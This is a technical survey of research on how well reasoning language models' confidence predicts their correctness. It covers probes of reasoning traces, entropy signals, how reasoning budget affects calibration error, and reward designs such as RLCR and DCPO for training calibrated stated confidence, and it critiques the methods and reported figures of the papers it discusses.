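Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used no hidden states at all. For each token in a trace by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small long-reasoning model, they took the 20 most likely candidates and calculated

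$$c = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\log P(j)$$

where $P(j)$ is the probability of the $j$th candidate. This number is high when the model is confident, because the unlikely candidates then have tiny probabilities. A small neural network read the last 2,048 of these values and predicted whether the answer was right.

The training and test sets shared no questions, so the network could not succeed by memorising them. But because the AUROCs pool runs from all the test questions, it could still score well by learning what confidence looks like on hard questions. The network is not given the length of a trace directly, though padding could reveal it for traces shorter than 2,048 tokens, and the study has no length-only baseline.

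Its voting experiment does compare runs on the same question. The model answered each question 128 times, and each answer counted in proportion to the network's score. A score that reflected only difficulty would be the same for all 128 runs and leave the majority answer unchanged. Accuracy rose from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K and from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH, which is about two questions and one question out of 300. The test is demanding because the score helps only when it overturns a majority. However, values near the end of the trace predicted correctness better than values near the start, even when the network received equal numbers of each.

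### Entropy that never rises

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tracked a model's uncertainty about its answer as it worked through each problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a long-reasoning model, wrote one solution to each of 300 GSM8K problems. After every step, Zhao had the model complete the solution five times from there and calculated the entropy of the five answers.

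Zhao concludes that the shape of the decline in a solution's entropy matters, not its size. Solutions whose entropy fell at every step were right 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the others. The total fall in entropy from first step to last had almost no correlation with correctness (a rank correlation of −0.06).

Difficulty could explain both results more simply. Despite Zhao's description, the definition requires only that entropy never rises by more than 0.01. If all five answers to an easy problem agree from the first step onward, its entropy is 0 throughout, so it counts as falling at every step even though its total fall is 0. A hard problem starts with more disagreement, so its entropy has further to fall. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) provides some support for this, since Qwen2.5 and Gemma models gave more distinct answers to MATH problems with higher difficulty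 levels.

Zhao tried to rule out the possibility that early signals track only difficulty by grouping the problems according to how many of three separate runs agreed. The accuracy gap persisted, at 18 to 24 points in each group. But three runs are a crude measure of difficulty. If the model solves a problem 70% of the time, all three runs will be right about a third of the time, which puts the problem in the same group as those the model always solves. With only one solution per problem, Zhao could not compare different solutions to the same problem.

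Solution length also matters, because more steps give entropy more chances to rise. Entropy never rose in 81% of solutions with up to three steps, compared with 65% of those with six or more. The link between entropy never rising and correctness remained after a statistical adjustment for length, but it was weak (a partial correlation of 0.18).

The 22-point gap may be unusually large. Three repeats with other random seeds gave gaps of 5 to 14 points, and the full GSM8K test of 1,319 problems gave 11.5. The model's overall accuracy was 63% in the first experiment and about 90% on the full test. That difference is far too big to come from randomly sampling 300 problems, so something else in the set-up must have changed. On MATH-500 the gap was 33 points, but those problems also vary more in difficulty.

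### Features that rank runs and features that give good probabilities

Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, compared several kinds of early evidence by feeding each into the same forecasting method. The method assumes that a run is always in one of two hidden states, on course to succeed or not, and updates the odds after each piece of text:

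$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{evidence} \mid \text{on course})}{\Pr(\text{evidence} \mid \text{not on course})}$$

If the forecast chance of success is 50% and the model writes a kind of phrase that is twice as common in runs on course to succeed as in runs on course to fail, the forecast rises to 67%. The method also allows for a run switching between these two states.

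The kinds of evidence were a single running score, such as token entropy; phrases that signal checking or correction; and clusters of similar hidden states. The table shows how much each changed AUROC compared with the best of several standard baselines, one of which used trace length. The last column shows how much the Brier score changed when the running score was used in this method instead of its moving average. Negative numbers are improvements.

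| Test and model | AUROC: running score | phrases | hidden-state clusters | Brier: running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 level 5, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.017 | +0.110 | +0.062 | −0.156 |
| RIMO-N (olympiad problems), R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −0.043 | +0.030 | +0.054 | −0.163 |
| RIMO-N, Qwen3-14B | −0.065 | +0.045 | +0.074 | −0.133 |
| MATH-500 level 5, Qwen3-14B | −0.024 | −0.021 | −0.023 | −0.123 |
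| AIME 2025, 14B model | −0.107 | −0.004 | −0.029 | −0.182 |

The running score gave much better probabilities but usually worse rankings. This can happen because moving all the scores closer to the true success rate can improve the Brier score without making it easier to tell right runs from wrong ones. Phrases and hidden-state clusters improved the ranking in some cases, but the simpler baselines did at least as well on AIME and for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500.

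Of the studies that track a whole trace, this one has the best controls. Most of its models are long-reasoning models, it includes a length baseline, and the MATH-500 results above all come from one difficulty level. However, it still pools runs from different problems within that level, and its main figures use the forecast at the end of the trace. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on level 5, a combination of running score and text evidence had an AUROC of 0.500 after 5% of the trace, 0.586 after 25%, 0.733 after 75% and 0.786 at the end. David, by contrast, found most of the predictive power after only four tokens. The two studies used different signals, but one would expect this contrast if much of David's early signal was difficulty.

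### What would settle the question

Subhnil and colleagues call a wrong trace a capability gap if the model couldn't have solved the problem even from the start, and a near miss if it could still have recovered at every point they tested. Other wrong traces become unrecoverable partway through. A signal that detects only capability gaps tracks the problem's difficulty. To track the solution, it has to distinguish runs that go wrong from other runs on the same problem.

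A decisive experiment would use a long-reasoning model and competition problems that it solves between, say, 20% and 80% of the time. The researcher would sample perhaps 64 runs per problem and cut each off at the same number of tokens, before any intermediate answer appears. The model would then continue each partial run 32 times, to estimate its chance of success with a standard error of at most 9 percentage points. The researcher would train a probe on pairs of partial runs from other problems and test whether it ranks the partial runs on each problem by their chance of success. The baselines would be a probe of the hidden state before the first token of the trace, which can only reflect the question, and a classifier that reads the text so far.

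The continuations are essential because they let us estimate how predictable the outcome is at the cut. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, and at the cut half of its runs have a 70% chance of success and the other half 30%. A signal that identified the two groups perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.70 within that problem, so a probe that reached 0.60 would have achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. If every run still had a 50% chance, no signal could beat 0.5, and we could not judge the probe from a null result. Bulut's data suggest that the outcome often does remain uncertain. Of 148 partial solutions and fresh starts with mixed results in the first four attempts, 55 still succeeded in three to five of eight.

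## Does longer reasoning improve or degrade calibration?

Researchers vary the amount of reasoning by cutting one trace at successive points, starting a fresh run with a larger budget, or comparing runs that reason with runs that must answer immediately. These designs can lead to different conclusions about the same model's calibration.

Cutting a single reasoning trace at different points shows how confidence changes over work the model would have written anyway. Even with this method, the results conflict. Calibration improved along the trace in Yoon and colleagues' trivia experiments, but it worsened in Zhao's entropy study, where expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.186 to 0.312 over the steps of a solution.

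With a larger reasoning budget, a model may try another method, abandon a correct answer, or continue past the point where it would have stopped. The difference is even greater when reasoning is compared with direct answers, because a model that has to answer a competition problem immediately is often guessing.

Comparing runs that happened to differ in length is no substitute for any of these. Models tend to write more on problems they find hard, so longer runs would tend to look overconfident even if the extra reasoning had helped.

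When to measure confidence depends on how it will be used. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) matches confidence before reasoning to deciding how much effort a problem needs, confidence during reasoning to deciding whether to stop early, and confidence after reasoning to combining the answers of several runs.

### Accuracy and confidence rising together

Suppose a larger budget has the following effect on a set of problems.

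| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Mean confidence | 75% | 92% |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 15 points | 12 points |
| Mean confidence in right answers | 85% | about 94% |
| Mean confidence in wrong answers | 60% | 85% |

Longer reasoning improved calibration as measured by the overall gap, with overconfidence falling from 15 points to 12, but the model also became much more confident in its mistakes. The difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 25 points to about 9, so a user would probably find it harder to pick out the mistakes.

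Part of the rise in confidence on wrong answers may come from a change in which answers are wrong. With the small budget, the model gets 40 of 100 problems wrong. Suppose the large budget corrects 20 of them, and the model's confidence with the small budget was 45% on those 20 and 75% on the other 20. Average confidence on wrong answers then rises 25 points, from 60% to 85%, but confidence on the problems that stay wrong rises only 10 points, from 75% to 85%.

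Confidence in wrong answers can rise even in a perfectly calibrated model. The rational reasoner described earlier works until its confidence reaches a set level. Raising that level from 80% to 95% reduces its errors from 20% of problems to 5%, but increases its confidence in each wrong answer from 80% to 95%. Confidence in wrong answers is useful to know for anyone who relies on the model, but it doesn't measure calibration.

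### Larger budgets for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set low, medium and high reasoning budgets for OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's interface offers these three levels. For Claude, the researchers estimated how many tokens each level used and set matching limits. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

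The results, averaged over the two models, depended on whether the extra reasoning produced better answers:

- On GPQA, going from the low to the high budget raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5% (presumably percentage points).
- On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several unstated steps, accuracy was already fairly high and neither figure changed much.
- On SimpleQA, which consists of hard factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

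The SimpleQA result makes sense because the benchmark's questions test recall. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A model that doesn't remember the name can write several more pages without getting any closer to it, but the extra reasoning may still make a guess look better supported.

According to the paper's abstract, the models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but according to the body, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average. Part of the evidence for the abstract's claim is that, with a larger reasoning budget, the models gave more answers with a stated confidence of 90% to 95%, and a smaller share of those answers were correct. A calibrated model's accuracy on them would have stayed between 90% and 95%. This is better evidence of overconfidence than a rise in confidence on wrong answers, although the figures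 pool all the datasets.

Mei and colleagues also looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every budget. ECE on these rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. When every answer is wrong, accuracy is zero in each bin, so ECE equals the mean confidence. Using the same questions at every budget keeps the set of wrong answers fixed, but the researchers still chose those questions knowing that the model had got them wrong. The rational reasoner would also show a rise on problems it got wrong at both stopping levels, so a rise of 2 points is not very worrying by itself.

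The study gives no separate result for mathematics. Most of its mathematics questions are on abstract algebra, which it reports together with four other MMLU subjects (accounting, medicine, international law and sociology). Every model scored above 90% on this combined set, which leaves little room to detect overconfidence. GPQA is probably the closest guide to mathematics, because a model can often work out the answers to its science questions, but it is a multiple-choice test and covers much besides calculation.

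In another experiment, the researchers used extra reasoning to check the confidence instead of the answer. A fresh copy of the model read the question, the earlier trace and the answer, then gave a new confidence. It could not change the answer, so accuracy stayed the same and any change in ECE had to come from the confidence.

A neutral request for a second opinion raised the average ECE slightly. Asking the model to find flaws lowered ECE for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, most clearly on SimpleQA. On one chemistry question that o3-mini got wrong, its confidence stayed at 95% after the neutral request but fell to 75% after the request for flaws. Claude's calibration got worse, and the share of its confidence ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

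This suggests that the purpose of the extra reasoning matters as well as its length. But asking a model to find flaws may lower its confidence in correct and incorrect answers alike, which would reduce ECE for any overconfident model. The study reports no ranking measure such as AUROC, so it doesn't establish that the models got better at recognising their own mistakes.

### Budgets set by the wording of the prompt

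Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that calibration first improves with more reasoning and then gets worse, because the model commits to a wrong hypothesis and accumulates apparent support for it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a non-reasoning model, on 47 trick questions, many of them mathematical (counting, probability, set theory and modular arithmetic).

The researchers set each of the four budgets with a different instruction. For the shortest budget, they told the model to answer directly, and for the longest, they told it to explore several approaches and check its work. They then asked the model for a confidence between 0 and 1. The next table gives their results, with mean confidence calculated as accuracy plus the reported gap.

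| Instruction | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Structured step-by-step solution | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The ECE figures can't be right. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so with direct answers it must be at least 0.493, more than ten times the reported value. The other three rows have the same problem.

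If the gaps are correct, they are evidence against the theory. The longest instruction halved the model's overconfidence, because accuracy rose by 28 points while confidence, already near the top of the scale, rose by only 3. Even the reported ECE doesn't fit the theory, since it is highest for brief reasoning and lowest for the longest, and the theory predicts the lowest value somewhere in the middle. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge this mismatch and call the evidence preliminary.

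Their mathematical argument doesn't support the claim either. They assume that the model's first hypothesis determines whether its answer is right, and that confidence grows as the model writes more in support of that hypothesis. If both assumptions hold, overconfidence must grow. But the first also implies that accuracy is the same at every budget, and accuracy clearly varied here.

Only 574 of the 1,368 responses counted as valid trap-question responses. A response had to contain a confidence that the researchers could extract, so hedged responses were more likely to drop out, and this may have happened more often under some instructions than others. The larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, answered only without reasoning. Accuracy fell from 0.732 under one instruction to 0.653 under a longer one, but with so few questions even this drop could be chance.

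### Estimates of other people's confidence

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. The model read statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and guessed whether the scientists had assigned each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. Accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The model also increasingly overstated the scientists' confidence as the budget grew to a few hundred tokens. The same happened in a similar test on whether various substances cause cancer.

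The study bears little on mathematics because it measures whether a model can identify the confidence label the IPCC gave a climate statement, not how confident the model is in its own answer. A model could be 99% sure that the label was "low". The task also depends on information that reasoning can't supply. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, could search the web, its accuracy on the climate statements rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. A mathematics problem may already contain everything the model needs.

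### Why base models are calibrated when they answer directly

Nakkiran and colleagues give the most developed explanation of how reasoning could damage calibration, though it concerns agreement among a model's answers rather than the model's stated confidence. They measured agreement over 50 answers to each question and scored whether the most common answer was right.

The study compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with instruct models, which were trained further to follow instructions. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, on mathematics, after step-by-step reasoning. The two mathematics sets were GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mostly of competition-level problems.

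Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on both mathematics and trivia when they answered without reasoning, and small models did about as well as large ones. Nobody had trained the models to make the agreement among their answers match their accuracy, so the researchers looked for an explanation in pretraining.

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\ell = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

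where $x$ is the question, $y_i$ is the $i$th token of the text that really followed it, and $y_{<i}$ is the text before that token. The loss is low when the model gave the real text a high probability.

Suppose a model gives its favoured answer 70% of the time on a group of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. If we treat all other answers as a single alternative, the model's average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Giving the favoured answer 60% of the time would reduce the loss to 0.673. A miscalibrated model could always lower its loss with a simple adjustment like this, so we would expect training to make it.

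The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment would lower its loss. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the favoured answer by the same factor, which can depend on the model's confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and that this adjustment is easy if the model can predict its own answer. The paper proves only weaker versions of these assumptions.

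### Why foresight matters during generation

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can make the adjustment only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. To do this it needs what Nakkiran and colleagues call its intermediate confidence, the probability that the response will end in the favoured answer, given the text so far. Write $g_i$ for this probability after token $i$. To multiply the favoured answer's probability by $r$ before rescaling, the model has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

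$$1 + (r-1)\,g_i$$

and then rescale. Lowering a share of 70% to 60% requires $r = 0.643$.

In the divisibility problem, suppose the model answers 300, which is wrong, 70% of the time. If it has to answer directly, it writes the number first. Writing 300 makes $g_i$ equal to 1, so the probability of that option is multiplied by 0.643. Writing any other number makes $g_i$ equal to 0, so the probability is multiplied by 1. After rescaling, the probability of 300 falls to 60%. The only information the model needs for this adjustment is how often it would answer 300.

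A model that reasons first might open by subtracting multiples or by looking at last digits. Suppose the first opening leads to 300 in 90% of runs and the second in 10%. The right factors are then 0.68 and 0.96, but to apply them the model must predict where each opening tends to lead before it has done the work. If it can't distinguish the openings, it gives both the same factor, and their probabilities are unchanged after rescaling. The same difficulty arises later, when the model is about to omit the multiples of 10, because it would have to predict that this step makes 300 more likely.

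Reasoning helps on hard problems because the model doesn't know the answer before it writes out its reasoning. For the same reason, the pressure towards calibration no longer works on these problems.

### Underconfidence from weak majorities

Base models lost their calibration when they reasoned because they became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak majority. For example, 35 of 50 runs on a problem might reach the right answer while the other 15 make different mistakes and reach many different wrong answers. The model's confidence is then 70%. If this happens on every problem, the majority answer is right 100% of the time and the calibration error is 0.30.

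An underconfident reasoning model may be more useful than a calibrated model that doesn't reason. Suppose that when a model answers directly, its most common answer has a 20% share of the samples and is right on 20% of problems. Its calibration error is 0 and its Brier score is 0.16. With reasoning, its most common answer has a 70% share and is right on every problem. The calibration error rises to 0.30, but the Brier score improves to 0.09.

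Whether 70% is too low also depends on what it predicts. It equals the chance that a single run is right, so it meets the standard that Finlay and colleagues set for confidence before reasoning. It is too low only as an estimate of the chance that the majority answer is right.

The researchers also tested the role of foresight directly. They took five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained a small add-on for each to predict the distribution of the model's final answers to GSM8K questions without writing any reasoning. Across all three response styles, calibration tended to be good where the add-on predicted the answers well and poor where it did not.

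The theory predicts this correlation, but the evidence comes from only 15 combinations of model and answering style. Most of the badly predicted combinations involve reasoning, so any other difference between reasoning and direct answers could produce the same correlation. The most informative exception is the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in full sentences. Even without reasoning, the model was poorly calibrated and the add-on predicted its answers poorly.

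### Post-training and agreement

The theory applies to models trained with cross-entropy loss, so it does not predict that models will be calibrated after preference training or reinforcement learning. Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. In the best-controlled comparison, Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated than a version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated.

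That comparison shows the effect of one kind of preference training on one model, not the effect of RLVR. The theory also specifies only when calibration should hold, not whether a model that loses it will be overconfident or underconfident.

With step-by-step reasoning, the instruct models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Difficulty may explain the difference. On easy problems, most runs are right and the wrong answers vary, but on harder ones many runs may make the same mistake, so a large majority can be wrong. In an extreme case, Yang's models trained with reinforcement learning settled on a single wrong answer for some problems.

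Reasoning can also improve the calibration of agreement, as it did in Welch and colleagues' study of problems with images. This doesn't contradict the theory, because those models had already been through post-training and so weren't guaranteed to be calibrated even before they reasoned.

Nakkiran and colleagues' findings are also compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were better calibrated than instruct models, most of which were overconfident. Yoon and colleagues measured stated confidence, and a model could state too high a confidence at the end of each run even if its runs agree too little.

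### Newer models

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solve a problem. It describes both as notably miscalibrated on mathematics and logical reasoning. On logic, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.483 before solving. Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

On logic, Claude's confidence became both less accurate and less useful for ranking. Part of the change may be due to the question, since the model predicts different things before and after a run. The study found that solving the problem often improved both measures elsewhere, so the logic result is not typical. These figures can't be applied to mathematics, where a model can sometimes check its result by a second method.

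*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) finds that Qwen3-8B's confidence was systematically higher than its accuracy on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). This doesn't show whether longer reasoning increased or reduced the overconfidence.

### When each answer holds

If a model is overconfident on average, the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy shrinks when accuracy rises more than mean confidence does. When confidence is already near the top of the scale, as it was for Llama-3.1-8B, it has little room to rise, so almost any gain in accuracy narrows the gap. Longer reasoning should therefore reduce overconfidence on problems that the model can solve with more work, which included most of Podolak and Verma's mathematical questions. This doesn't mean that the model's confidence has become a better guide to which of its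 answers are wrong.

Longer reasoning tends to worsen calibration when confidence keeps rising after accuracy has stopped. This is clearest on SimpleQA, because its questions depend on memory. The same could happen in mathematics on problems beyond the model's ability, where it gives a wrong answer at every budget but produces more arguments for it as the budget grows. For most models, a test such as AIME contains both these problems and ones that longer reasoning helps solve, so the average result depends on the mix. As a model improves, its gains from a longer budget on the same test may be large at first, then almost disappear once it solves every problem within its reach.

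When confidence is measured by agreement between runs, the effect of reasoning depends most on how well calibrated the model is without it. A base model that answers directly is usually calibrated, and reasoning makes it underconfident on easy mathematics. A post-trained model lacks this initial calibration, so reasoning may bring its agreement closer to its accuracy, particularly if its mistakes differ from run to run. If the runs keep making the same mistake, agreement will be too high regardless of their length.

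## Can a different reward keep confidence calibrated?

Ordinary RLVR does not reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, and models trained this way usually state very high confidence. Several groups have made the reward depend on the stated confidence as well. In all the studies below, this greatly reduced calibration error on mathematics. The studies differ on whether it lowers accuracy and on what the confidence should be compared with during training.

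### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer. They then subtract the squared error of that confidence from the usual reward for correctness. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Under reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one earns −0.01.

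Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. Its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when the model states $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so accurate confidence earns the most. With that confidence, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right, as Damani and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1.

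The reward is also higher when the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, but the model can separate them into one half that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 50% of the time. If it states 70% for every answer, it earns 0.49 on average. If it states 90% for the first half and 50% for the second, it earns (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53.

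The correctness term needs enough weight to keep the model from preferring answers it knows are wrong. Without that term, the best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being correct is $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.16 when $p$ is 80% and 0 when the answer is certainly wrong. The model would then get a higher expected reward by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. If correctness had half its present weight, a certainly wrong answer would still have a higher expected reward than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct. A weight of 1 is the smallest that removes this incentive.

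### Why a logarithmic penalty can favour a wrong answer

The logarithmic score also rewards accurate probabilities, but no weight on correctness makes it completely safe. The reward would be

$$R = \lambda c + c\ln q + (1-c)\ln(1-q)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and accurate confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, which is more than the average reward for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

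Raising $\lambda$ to 5 limits the problem to answers with less than about a 1.8% chance of being correct, but no value of $\lambda$ eliminates it, because the expected logarithmic penalty eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $p$ as $p$ approaches 0. The squared error avoids this because it is bounded. Restricting stated confidence to between 1% and 99% would also bound the logarithmic penalty, and a $\lambda$ of about 4.6 would then be enough.

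### What RLCR achieved on mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same Big-Math problems with ordinary RLVR and with RLCR. The RLCR model wrote its solution and answer, then a short analysis of its uncertainty, then its confidence as a number. In one variant, they first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had written the analysis. These examples contained no confidence values.

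| Training | Maths: accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | Out of domain: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

On mathematics, RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Its Brier score was 0.17, but a model with the RLVR model's accuracy would score about 0.18 if, on each of the three mathematics tests, it always stated its average accuracy on that test as its confidence. So without the warm-up, most of the improvement came from stating lower confidence overall, and only a little from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

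The warm-up improved ranking more than ECE. Damani and colleagues had added it because the analyses on mathematics were generic and seldom referred to particular steps of the solution. With the warm-up, the model's AUROC was 0.78, the same as that of the separate language model they trained to judge the RLVR model's answers. But its accuracy on other kinds of question was 7 points lower than with plain RLCR, possibly because the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned.

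To find out whether the written analysis or the reward improved calibration, the researchers tested models trained on HotpotQA both with and without the analysis. ECE was 0.37 for RLVR and 0.34 when they prompted the same model to analyse its uncertainty. It was 0.03 for RLCR and only 0.09 when they told that model to skip the analysis. The reward accounted for most of the improvement, at least on these questions.

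They also tested whether the model's confidences were consistent with one another. If a model gives several different answers to one question and only one can be right, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 100%. The HotpotQA-trained model's totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded 100% on unfamiliar questions, though by less than the RLVR model's did.

### Whether accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions

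Ma and colleagues argue that combining the two aims in one reward makes them interfere with each other. Their Proposition 4.2 concerns an overconfident model on a single problem. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy and $C$ its average confidence over all the responses it might write. The calibration objective minimises a loss such as $(C - A)^2$.

The gradient of each objective is the direction of change in the model that improves that objective fastest. Under the proposition, the two gradients conflict whenever $C$ is greater than $A$ and right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. A small step towards better calibration would then lower accuracy, because reducing overconfidence shifts probability away from high-confidence responses, which are right more often than the others.

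The proof, however, holds accuracy fixed inside the calibration loss. It differentiates $C$ but not $A$, although both change with the model. Write $d$ for the difference between average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. For the squared loss, the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict, is

$$-2(C-A)\,A(1-A)\,d \quad \text{with } A \text{ fixed}$$

$$+2(C-A)\,A(1-A)\,(1-d) \quad \text{with } A \text{ free to change}$$

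An overconfident model has $d$ below 1, so the second expression is positive. The gradients therefore agree under the squared loss once the derivation is complete.

Suppose a model is right in 40% of runs and states 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 89%, which is 49 points above its accuracy. If training turns a tenth of all runs from wrong to right, accuracy rises to 50% and average confidence to 90%, so the gap shrinks to 40 points. The proof counts the one-point rise in confidence as harm but omits the ten-point rise in accuracy.

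The fixed-accuracy version does apply to training that compares each confidence with the problem's current success rate. With a success rate of 40%, as in this example, right answers at 95% confidence are further from the target than wrong ones at 85%, so the calibration reward is higher for the wrong answers. But Damani and colleagues compare each confidence with that run's own outcome. The squared error is then 0.0025 for a right answer at 95% and 0.72 for a wrong one at 85%, so in an overconfident model their calibration term pushes towards accuracy.

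Their reward can work against accuracy in the opposite case, when confidence is low. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one, compared with 1 under ordinary RLVR. That is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. On hard problems, where an accurate confidence is low, the model might therefore learn more slowly to solve them. (If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this effect disappears for a group of runs that all state the same confidence.)

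Even a real conflict between gradients would not contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem identifies where the reward is highest, while the proposition describes small steps from one starting point. Two objectives can have the same best point even if their gradients point in different directions elsewhere. Unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some step improves both objectives. In the example above, the model could move probability from wrong answers to right ones and state lower confidence after each answer.

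### Separate rewards for the reasoning and the confidence

Another reason to keep the two rewards apart is that combining them makes the credit for a solution depend on the confidence stated after it. Suppose two runs reach the right answer by equally good reasoning, but one states 90% confidence and the other 30%. Under RLCR they earn 0.99 and 0.51, and training applies that difference to every token, including the reasoning.

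Ma and colleagues avoid this with Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Correctness determines the advantage for the tokens before the marker, and the accuracy of the confidence determines the advantage for the tokens after it. Both parts still share the model's parameters, so DCPO separates only how credit is assigned.

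The target confidence is the average of the run's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group of eight runs. If six of the eight runs are right, the target is 0.875 for a right run and 0.375 for a wrong one. The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target.

Because the reward uses absolute difference, it pushes confidence away from the true rate, towards 0 or 1, when the model can't tell which of its runs are right. If six of eight runs are right, the accurate confidence is 0.75, but stating it gives an average error of 0.19, while stating 0.875 gives only 0.125. If two of eight are right, the lowest error comes from stating 0.125 instead of the accurate 0.25. The paper's proof that DCPO gives accurate confidences assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, under which only the true probability is optimal,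 but absolute error is not such a rule.

On five mathematics tests, DCPO training reduced the average ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence in non-thinking mode from 0.435 to 0.128. The model's accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as the 60.4% of a GRPO-trained model. Its AUROC was 0.914 on AIME 2024 and 0.951 on AIME 2025, but each test has only 30 problems, and these figures mostly reflect differences in difficulty between problems.

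Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the separation of rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. Some of this harm may come from the absolute error or the mixed target rather than the lack of separation, because RLCR doesn't separate the rewards either and its ECE in the same study was 0.139.

### How much accuracy RLCR costs

Two later papers report new runs of RLCR under their own conditions: the CALIBER paper by Finlay and colleagues, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026). The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The figures for Qwen3-14B are averages over the individual tests.

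| Study | Model | Accuracy: correctness only | RLCR | ECE: correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.372 | 0.139 |
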